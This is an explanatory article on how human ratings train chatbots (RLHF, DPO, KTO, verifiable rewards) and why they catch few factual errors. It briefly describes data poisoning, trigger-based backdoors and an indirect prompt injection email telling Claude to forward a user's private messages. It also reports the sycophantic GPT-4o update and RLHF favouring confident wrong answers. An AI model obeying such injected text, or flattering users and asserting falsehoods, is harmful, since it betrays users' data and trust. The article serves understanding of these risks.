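# Human feedback on chatbot answers and whether it can filter inaccurate or dangerous training data

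## At which stage of a chatbot's training does human feedback come in?

Human feedback, meaning people's judgments of a chatbot's answers, comes in near the end of training, when the chatbot's language model can already write. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Developers train the model first on an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web, and then on much smaller sets of material that teach it to answer questions and to decline some of them.

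Web pages contain mistakes, hoaxes, outdated advice and instructions for hurting people. By the time anyone rates an answer, the model has already learned from any of this material that its developer failed to remove.

### Three kinds of training data

Training data includes example answers and ratings as well as documents such as web pages. Developers use documents for pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. They use example answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good replies to prompts (whatever users type). In a later stage, they use ratings from people called raters to make well-rated kinds of answer more likely. Researchers call these ratings preference data. Developers call everything after pretraining post-training.

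| Kind of data | What one item looks like | Who produces it | Where developers mainly use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | A web page of cleaning tips | Anyone who publishes online, plus publishers and AI models | Pretraining |
| Example answers | "How do I disinfect a counter?" with a good reply | Paid workers, experts, AI models | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Ratings | The same question with two replies and a mark for the better one | Paid workers, experts, ordinary users, AI models | Preference training |

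Anthropic and OpenAI both count human feedback as training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists web pages and software code in the same corpus as "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning." OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the company's users, human trainers and researchers as sources, alongside the public internet and its business partners.

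Companies now spend heavily on human feedback, but it still amounts to a tiny fraction of the text a model learns from. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a ratings contract of about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 50,000 years to read it all. By contrast, about 40 contractors did the human work for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The training set held example answers for roughly 13,000 prompts and rankings of answers for roughly 33,000.

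### One web page, from crawler to chatbot

A page of household cleaning tips might include its author's false claim that vinegar disinfects a kitchen counter as well as bleach does. Further down, a commenter might give directions for making a poisonous gas from products under the sink.

The website's owner can act first, by correcting the page or deleting the comment. The owner can also use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away. OpenAI collects pages for training with a program called GPTBot, and Anthropic uses one called ClaudeBot. Both companies say they design these crawlers to respect such requests, though the crawlers may still collect a copy of the page from another site.

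The developer's engineers then do data filtering, which means removing documents, or parts of them, before the model learns from them. According to the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times more data than a model ends up using. OpenAI lists keyword rules and automated classifiers among its tools against illegal content, and it also filters web text for quality and safety. The gas directions contain words that such tools can look for. The vinegar sentence is harder to catch because it is well formed and on a harmless subject, so a program would have to know something about disinfectants to flag it.

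Suppose both passages get through. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token on the page, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more likely next time. One page changes little, but the effect adds up if thousands of other pages repeat the vinegar claim. Pages with sound advice have the opposite effect. Nobody rates the model's output at this stage, and according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), pretraining cannot take account of people's evaluations of it.

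Developers do still choose the training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can see how this works. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes giving extra weight to higher-quality text and then adding a short "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it math, code and general knowledge. The team deliberately included some instruction examples in that stage too, so the line between pretraining and post-training is not sharp.

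Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not yet reliably answer questions. In an example from The RLHF Book, a large base model was given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was." It supplied George W. Bush and then went on about who was governor of Florida that year. A base model given the start of a sentence about vinegar and bleach might well continue it as the cleaning page did.

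Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage at which a person can counter either passage by showing the model a better reply. A worker might write an accurate answer about disinfecting counters, or a polite refusal to explain how to make the gas. Training a chatbot to decline harmful requests is called refusal training, and it uses both example answers and ratings. But someone has to think of the question, and the vinegar claim may never come up among thousands of prompts that have to cover everything from poems to tax forms. The writer can also get the answer wrong, so their sources matter. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, a leaked document, reportedly from the data-labeling firm Surge AI, listed websites that gig workers were to use or avoid while helping to train Claude. AI models also write many example answers, and those can be wrong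 too.

Next, the chatbot produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the best one or ranks them all. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a rater would score an answer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the choices. If one answer recommends vinegar, the other recommends bleach, and the rater knows that bleach is right, training makes the vinegar answer less likely. If both recommend vinegar, the rater can only choose the clearer or friendlier one. Lambert writes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives, and that sometimes every answer is wrong.

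The gas directions are easier for a rater to judge, because preferring a refusal requires no knowledge of chemistry. But the outcome still depends on what the developer tells raters to prioritize. When collecting training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed that priority for their final tests.

People also do less of this work than the phrase "human feedback" implies. Ettinger and colleagues finished training Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning that relies heavily on tasks where a program can check the result, such as math problems. AI models can also supply preferences in place of people. According to Lambert, no one outside the companies that make the newest chatbots knows how much they depend on human preferences and how much on those of AI models.

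After release, the company can put separate filters around the model. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes real-time classifiers meant to stop the model from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Filters aimed at weapons may not catch a recipe based on kitchen products, and they won't catch the error about vinegar. A user who spots that error can press the thumbs-down button, but this does not immediately correct the model. Anthropic lists such feedback among the data it may use in training, so any benefit comes with later training, if at all.

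### Two meanings of "filter"

Filtering bad training data can mean keeping it out of what the model learns, or making the model less likely to repeat what it has learned. An engineer who deletes a page of bad advice about cleaning with vinegar before pretraining is filtering in the first sense, while a rater who marks down an answer that gives this advice contributes to the second.

Preference training is easy to confuse with filtering the training data because either can produce a chatbot that does not recommend vinegar. Preference training changes the model itself by adjusting the same internal numbers that pretraining set, while the classifiers that companies add at deployment are more like a screen in front of the model. But preference training does not remove the page with the vinegar claim from the collection or repeat pretraining without it. The model may give a good answer to the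 question that raters saw and still produce the old claim when a user words the question differently or asks for an article on natural cleaning.

A developer also cannot delete the sentence from the finished model, because models do not store text like a database, as Anthropic explains in its notice on how it trains them. Anthropic invites people to report false personal information in Claude's answers and promises a reasonable effort to correct it, but warns that the complexity of the models may not always allow a correction.

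A company could ask people to grade web pages and then remove the pages with poor grades. This kind of data filtering is a different job from rating a chatbot's answers, and it has to happen before the model trains on the pages.

### Why raters see answers and not documents

According to the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published for their final tests, raters received a task that a user had submitted and several answers to it, and judged whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. The rating form included boxes for invented facts and harmful advice. Raters could compare a summary with the article a user had pasted in, but they had no such text for checking the answer to an ordinary question, such as one about disinfectants.

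OpenAI and Anthropic both explain that a model does not keep access to its training data once training ends. OpenAI calls its models "learning machines, not databases." An answer about vinegar, for example, may reflect small adjustments made to the model from thousands of pages, some right and some wrong, and may not have a single page as its source.

Researchers can sometimes trace a chatbot's answer back to its training data. Ettinger and colleagues say that their open release lets people do this for Olmo 3's reasoning, which they believed no other model of its type allowed at the time. Tracing requires access to all the training data, which most companies do not publish. It would also make rating much slower. Ratings are practical because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, and raters would lose that advantage if they had to investigate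 where each claim came from.

A careful rater can still search the web and learn that vinegar is a poor substitute for bleach, and might even find the cleaning page. But marking the answer down doesn't remove the page from the training data, and Anthropic says it may reuse training material for newer versions of its models. Unless someone also reports the problem to the people who filter documents, the next model can learn the same mistake.

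### Planted text, and false pages that a chatbot reads live

The false claim discussed so far has been an honest mistake. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data, including ratings, to change how the trained model behaves. A vinegar company would be attempting it if it flooded the web with false pages so that future chatbots would recommend its product. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Raters who never type the phrase won't see the bad answer, so they can't mark it down.

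Both differ from a case users see more often, in which a chatbot searches the web during a conversation and relies on what it finds. The search tool fetches the cleaning page and gives its text to the model along with the user's question. The model may repeat the vinegar claim, but its internal numbers don't change. Once the owner corrects the page, or the search returns a better one, the error can disappear without retraining.

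OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to gather pages for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search function, according to Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024). Dates can also help show whether a claim came from training data. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 5, so if that model repeats a claim that first appeared online that August, the claim probably came from a search result or something the user pasted in.

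Attackers can also exploit what a chatbot reads while in use. Anthropic (2026) describes an email with hidden instructions for Claude to forward the user's private messages to the attacker. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a standard vocabulary for such attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The OECD's summary of it lists poisoning and indirect prompt injection as separate categories. In a presentation on the subject, Vassilev groups attacks by when they happen, placing poisoning among attacks on training and manipulation of a finished model among attacks on its use.

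According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT trains further on people's conversations unless they opt out. If ChatGPT reads the cleaning page during a search and repeats the vinegar claim to a user who has not opted out, the claim could still enter the training data through that conversation.

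## How do human ratings change a chatbot's answers?

Human ratings change how often a chatbot gives each possible answer. If several people ask it the same question, the replies will differ because the program picks each token partly at random, using probabilities it learned in training. For example, a chatbot might recommend vinegar as a disinfectant in three replies out of ten. After preference training, that could fall to one in ten or rise to six in ten, depending on which replies raters liked.

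*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim of using human ratings as selecting the desired responses from a model's much wider knowledge and abilities. For example, a developer may want the model to know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but certainly doesn't want the model to assert it half the time.

### Collecting the comparisons

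Raters usually compare answers from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

Other developers show raters two answers and ask how much better one is than the other. Lambert describes a five-step scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-step scale that doesn't allow ties. Anthropic used eight steps in its early work on Claude, but trained the reward model only on which answer the rater preferred, not on how strongly. The training data would have been the same whether the rater thought the losing answer was dangerous or slightly clumsy.

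Lambert says the answers should also come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model has its own tendencies. This limits which errors raters can correct. If the model recommends vinegar in three replies out of ten, a batch of four answers has about a 76 percent chance of including the mistake. If it does so once in a thousand replies, the chance is 0.4 percent, and the rater will probably never see it.

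### Turning choices into scores

Raters can't judge every answer a chatbot writes during training, so the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned chatbot with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the reward, instead of text. The reward is a score for one answer to one prompt.

The developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

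P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the reward for answer A. P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, and exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. If both answers have the same reward, the rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If A's reward is one point higher, the rater has a 73 percent chance of preferring A, and if it is two points higher, the chance is 88 percent.

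At first, the reward model's scores predict raters' choices poorly. For each comparison, the training software uses the formula to calculate P, the probability of the rater's choice. It then adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss, −log P, where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.11 if the reward model gave the rater's choice a 90 percent chance and 2.30 if it gave 10 percent, so the worst predictions cause the biggest corrections.

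This formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding five points to both answers does not change the result. A high reward therefore does not mean that an answer is true.

### Training the chatbot on the scores

The developer then gives the chatbot a new set of prompts. The chatbot answers each one, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the chatbot can change in one update. No one has to read the answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, without any human labels.

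The chatbot's training goal is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here, y is an answer to prompt x, π is the chatbot in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers x with y. The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), measures how much the two models differ. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers the new chatbot gives, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The developer chooses a positive number, β (beta), that sets how heavily training penalizes this difference.

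Without this penalty, the chatbot could end up giving everyone the same few high-scoring replies. It could also start producing strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, so the penalty keeps the chatbot's answers close to those.

The trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact best solution:

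π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers y, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β). Training only approximates this solution, because no computer can list every possible answer.

### A worked example with three answers

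Suppose a user asks whether vinegar disinfects a counter as well as bleach, and the chatbot has only three possible replies: a correct but hedged one ("Probably not, so I'd use bleach"), a confident but wrong one ("Yes, vinegar works just as well"), and "I don't know." The raters like confidence, so the wrong answer has the highest reward. The developer has set β to 0.5.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward / 0.5) | Old probability × exp(reward / 0.5) | New probability |
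|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, hedged | 0.50 | 1.0 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.37 |
| Confident, wrong | 0.30 | 1.5 | 20.09 | 6.03 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The products in the fifth column add up to 10.02, which is Z(x). Dividing each product by Z(x) gives the last column. The wrong answer's share has doubled, from 0.30 to 0.60. The correct answer was the most common reply before training and is now much less common than the wrong one, and "I don't know" has almost disappeared.

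Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in a chatbot's behavior, as it did here. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of half a point means that 62 percent of raters would choose the confident, wrong answer and 38 percent the hedged, correct one. If the raters had recognized the error and given the hedged answer 1.5 and the confident one 1.0, the same calculation would have given the wrong answer a probability of 0.18.

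The penalty stops the chatbot from giving the wrong answer every time. Doing so would earn a reward of 1.5 minus a penalty of 0.60, for a total of 0.90. The chatbot would get 0.99 by not changing at all, and it gets 1.15 with the mix in the table. With β at 2, the penalty for drifting is larger, and the probability of the wrong answer rises only to 0.38. With β at 0.1, it reaches 0.99.

A high β also makes errors from pretraining harder to correct. Suppose pretraining has left another chatbot recommending vinegar three times as often as bleach, and 60 percent of raters prefer the bleach answer. With β at 0.5, training raises bleach from 25 percent of replies to 43 percent, so most replies still recommend vinegar even though most raters were right. Lowering β to 0.1 would bring bleach to about 95 percent, but in the earlier example the same setting made 99 percent of answers wrong. The developer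 can use β to decide how strongly ratings count, but this doesn't make the ratings more accurate.

In the ideal solution, feedback can make a bad answer the model has learned very rare but not impossible, because exp(reward / β) is never zero. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however much raters would have liked it.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best solution also works backwards. If an answer's new probability depends on its reward, then the change in probability reveals the reward:

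r(x, y) = β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) would be very expensive to calculate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison and cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

P(A beats B) = σ(β × log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β × log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)])

The function σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The formula now depends only on the chatbot and its frozen copy, so the developer can train the chatbot directly to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the chatbot ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

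The two methods give the same result in the three-answer example. The confident answer's probability rose from 0.30 to 0.60, and 0.5 × log(0.60 / 0.30) is about 0.35. The hedged answer's probability fell from 0.50 to 0.37, which gives about −0.15. The gap is half a point, which equals the difference between the two rewards. So with the same raters and the same β, DPO's target also doubles the probability of the wrong answer.

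In the original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), DPO matched or beat PPO at summarizing and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists more stable training among DPO's advantages, along with lower complexity, which is its main attraction. Basic DPO, however, learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas in RLHF the reward model keeps scoring new answers as the chatbot changes.

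### Learning from a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down

Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, so a thumbs-up rates that answer without comparing it to another. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for using such ratings. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

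KTO also measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer, which one can write as s = log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. It then compares s with a reference point, z₀, which is an estimate of how far the chatbot has drifted overall. Training tries to make these losses small:

Approved answer: λ₁ × [1 − σ(β × (s − z₀))]

Disapproved answer: λ₂ × [1 − σ(β × (z₀ − s))]

The loss shrinks as s rises above z₀ for an approved answer, or falls below it for a disapproved one. If s rises for an approved answer only because of a crude change to everything the chatbot writes, z₀ rises too and cancels the gain. Here, β controls how quickly the losses level off. The developer uses the weights λ₁ and λ₂ (lambda) to set how much approval and disapproval count. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving disapproval more weight for goals such as preventing toxic answers, where avoiding the worst replies matters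 most.

Researchers tested KTO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, mostly using GPT-4 as the judge, and found that it matched or beat DPO. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded up to 90 percent of the approved answers. But they made most of their training data by splitting existing comparisons into approved and disapproved answers. Such data is cleaner than clicks from ordinary users, who may press a button because an answer was slow, rude or unwelcome.

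If training with KTO has already made an answer much more or less likely, a rating that points the other way has almost no further effect. This can protect the chatbot from careless ratings, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it may also keep the chatbot from learning correct but difficult examples. An expert's approval of the only accurate answer on a subject full of myths could be one such example.

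They also prove that DPO's best solution can favor an answer that most raters reject if the starting model leans toward it strongly enough, as in the vinegar and bleach example above. They expect KTO to handle such disagreements better. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to help train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to get facts right.

### InstructGPT

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022, made RLHF the standard way to train chatbots. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which could continue text but often failed to do what users asked. Ouyang and colleagues trained it using the steps above and report that the PPO stage took less than 2 percent as much computing as pretraining GPT-3.

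OpenAI hired the roughly 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI had chosen them partly by testing how well they spotted harmful text, and it answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, two raters agreed on which answer was better only about 73 percent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons, so usually no second rater could catch a mistake.

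The reward model correctly predicted about 72 percent of choices by raters whose work it had trained on, and about 70 percent of choices by other raters. Raters agreed with one another about as often. Ouyang and colleagues say the method aligned the language model with the preferences of these contractors and of the researchers who wrote their instructions, rather than with human values in general.

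Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. Both models had 175 billion parameters. Raters even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the full-size GPT-3. These comparisons measured what people liked, so OpenAI ran separate tests for truthfulness and toxicity.

The paper reports in its introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. It calls the improvement "small but significant" in the detailed results, where the smallest model did slightly worse than its GPT-3 counterpart. On tasks such as summarizing a document, where answers should use only the text provided, the rate of made-up information fell from 41 percent to 21 percent. Raters had that text in front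 of them, so this result is weak evidence about errors like the vinegar claim.

These figures compare InstructGPT with the original GPT-3, so some of the gain may come from the example answers and not from the ratings. OpenAI also told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, which made the model too cautious in some answers. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that no one could accurately predict the outcome. Ratings can therefore make a model more confident, as in the three-answer example, but a developer's instructions to raters can make it more cautious instead.

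The toxicity results depended heavily on the prompt. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did, because it had become better at following instructions. The version trained only on example answers produced the least toxic output, although raters liked it least.

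This is partly because OpenAI had raters put helpfulness first during training. Ouyang and colleagues say the model's greatest limitation may be that it tends to follow harmful instructions, and they planned to work on refusals later. But the experiment shows that ratings can make a model more pleasant in ordinary use while leaving it fully able to write material raters would have marked down.

### Who and what supplies the ratings today

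Developers now combine several sources of feedback. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains ChatGPT with many reward signals at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. OpenAI says the relative weight of these signals shapes the finished model.

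The three-answer example shows how much the weights can matter. If the developer adds one point to the correct answer, on top of the raters' scores, the wrong answer falls from 0.30 to 0.18. If the developer also doubles the weight of the raters' scores, the wrong answer rises to 0.37. The chatbot is then worse than when it started, even though the correct answer still gets the extra point.

Paid workers still choose between answers. Anthropic hires people through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing," according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to provoke bad answers. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 also has a section on crowd workers.

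In Lambert's account, the developer and the data company typically agree on detailed instructions, and ratings arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. Developers often discard more of the early batches because the quality is poor. They have to book work in mathematics and programming weeks ahead because demand is so high. Expertise was already an issue for InstructGPT, whose raters were generally told to skip answers they weren't qualified to judge. This avoids bad guesses but leaves technical errors uncorrected unless the developer finds someone who knows the subject.

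Outsiders can check very little of this. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no openly released model that comes with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Anthropic released some of its early comparisons, and Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models on them. But Anthropic mentions preference data only as a type of content in its training summary for Claude Opus 5, so readers can't tell how often raters chose an answer that was confident but wrong.

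Developers also use feedback from the people who use their chatbots. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says that it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec. An update that year made these clicks an additional reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made ChatGPT too eager to please. The company believes that this and other changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal," which had been limiting this behavior.

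OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users rarely check an answer against another source before clicking, and someone who already believes that vinegar works may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees.

Anthropic's documents are less specific. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists chats that users report through its feedback buttons or otherwise allow it to use, and adds that it may train on data from its employees' use of internal models. The Anthropic Transparency Hub entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, also mentions user feedback and bug reports. Neither document explains whether a thumbs-up acts as a reward or staff use the reports in another way, such as choosing conversations to turn into example answers.

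An AI model can compare answers in place of a person. A developer writes rules for what a good answer should be like and gives them to the model, along with a prompt and two answers. The model picks the answer that fits the rules better. The developer then uses that choice in training, just as they would use a person's. Researchers call this AI feedback. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work that used it to make chatbots safer, with people contributing only a written rubric.

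This is much cheaper than hiring raters, and Lambert says that many teams new to preference training skip human data altogether and use AI feedback or someone else's reward model. An AI judge can apply a clear rule, such as one against giving directions for making poisonous gas, to far more answers than people could read. It is less dependable on the vinegar question, because a rule requiring accurate answers doesn't specify which answer is accurate. If the judge learned from the same web pages as the chatbot, it may have learned the same error.

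People still write the rules under this arrangement, and Lambert says that developers now also have people write prompts and create tasks that are difficult for the best models.

**Automatic checkers.** For some tasks, a program can decide whether an answer is right. In mathematics, it can compare the chatbot's result with a known solution. It can also check whether an answer followed certain instructions. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can use the results to build comparisons automatically, marking a correct answer as better than an incorrect one. The developer can also skip the reward model and give the chatbot a reward whenever its answer passes the check. Researchers call these verifiable rewards.

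A confident tone doesn't affect the score from this kind of checker. If the correct answer in the three-answer example earned one point and the other two earned none, the correct answer would rise from 0.50 to 0.88, and the wrong one would fall to 0.07. "I don't know" would fall to 0.05, because it gets the same score as a wrong answer in a simple pass-or-fail test. The developer would need a trusted answer about vinegar for the program to check against. Collections of math problems come with solutions, but most questions people ask a chatbot about cleaning, health or history don't, so someone has to find the correct answer before a program can reward it.

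## Do human raters notice false statements?

Raters catch some false statements and miss many. To catch one, a rater has to be shown an answer that contains it, recognize that it is false, and mark the answer down for it even if the rest is appealing.

### False statements that never come up

Raters judge only the answers that the developer samples for them. Suppose a chatbot makes a particular false claim once in every 100,000 answers. If raters read 100,000 answers, the chance that none of them contains the claim is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37 percent. Raters would have to read about 300,000 answers to get that chance below 5 percent. More generally, if a claim appears in a small share p of answers and raters read n of them, the chance that nobody sees it is about exp(−pn).

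A chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day would repeat the claim about 1,000 times a day. It has probably learned many other false claims. If there are 10,000 of them and each is this rare, about 3,700 will not appear in the 100,000 answers that raters read.

This calculation assumes that raters see the same mix of questions that users ask. A developer can make raters more likely to see a mistake by choosing prompts on subjects where mistakes are common or serious, but then someone has to suspect the mistake in advance. The reward model can't fully make up for missing comparisons either. If no comparison involved vinegar, the reward model's scores on that subject depend largely on the same web pages that the chatbot learned from.

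### How often crowdworkers spot factual errors

Even when an answer contains a false statement, a rater's overall score may barely reflect it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) lists ten ways an answer can go wrong. It can be harmful or ungrammatical, or go beyond what a chatbot can do, for example by offering to make a phone call. It can repeat itself, contradict itself, go off topic, ignore instructions about format or length, or refuse a reasonable request. It can also misstate something in the user's request or be factually wrong.

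Crowdworkers marked which of these errors each answer contained, and a separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, most of them from four language models. The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each kind of error lowers the score and drops the kinds that explain little of it.

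Refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it far less. Four kinds of error, including harmfulness, had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest, each appearing in less than 1 percent of answers.

This could mean that people don't mind false statements much or don't notice them. The second explanation probably explains much of it, because refusals are easy to see but checking facts takes work. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, workers scored 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. The regression also treats an answer as accurate if the workers missed its errors. Either way, training on such scores rewards a chatbot more for answering everything than for being right, much as "I don't know" almost disappeared in the three-answer example.

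In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made the models answer either cautiously or with great authority. They also checked a smaller sample of answers themselves to estimate how many contained factual errors.

| Tone of the answers | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
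| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most errors by the researchers' count. They reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in answers with a normal tone, and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. Using simple or complex language made no significant difference to the crowdworkers' count.

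The workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by their pay, few spent long on it. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, and the median worker made more than £13 an hour, which means spending less than three minutes on each pair.

The researchers acknowledge that their count is only an estimate, and they knew what they were testing. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But a gap this large would matter even if the researchers were somewhat too strict. If raters recognize the rare claim in the earlier calculation only one time in five, the chance that 100,000 ratings never flag it rises from 37 percent to 82 percent.

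Some of the statements that workers marked as false may have been true. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different question. Workers rated the mismatched answers lower more than 97 percent of the time, so most were paying attention. But they also marked these answers as factually wrong more often, although a statement doesn't become false because it answers the wrong question. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and then find faults to match.

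Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, the only model in the experiment that had gone through full RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters liked equally well. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. It is preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

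### Why preference labels are unreliable

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had eight highly ranked reward models score both answers in every comparison in Anthropic-HH, the collection of early comparisons that Anthropic released. They then counted how many models agreed with the human rater on each comparison.

All eight agreed with the rater in 37 percent of comparisons, and four to seven agreed in another 37 percent. In 19 percent, only one to three agreed, and in 7 percent none did. The last two groups make up just over a quarter of the data, including 39 percent of comparisons about harmlessness and 21 percent of those about helpfulness.

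A reward model can be wrong too, so three people went through a sample of 160 comparisons and explained their judgments. Unlike the original raters, they could answer "both are good" or "both are bad." Their agreement with one another ranged only from fair to moderate on a standard scale. From their notes, the researchers identified six causes of unreliable labels:

| Cause | Labels that all eight reward models and most of the new raters rejected | Comparisons where both answers were bad | Comparisons where the new raters disagreed |
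|---|---|---|---|
| The original rater made a mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| The question was a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Raters had different priorities | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Raters had different standards for what was good enough | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers were harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers were false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

These percentages come from small samples, so they are only rough estimates of how common each cause is. Some of the rating mistakes were obvious. When someone asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, one answer suggested a dog bed and toys, but the original rater preferred the other answer, which advised talking to the dog and letting it explain what it needed.

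The last row matters most for false statements, because raters who must choose between two false answers endorse one of them. Yeh and colleagues recommend giving raters a "both are bad" button so that developers can discard such comparisons.

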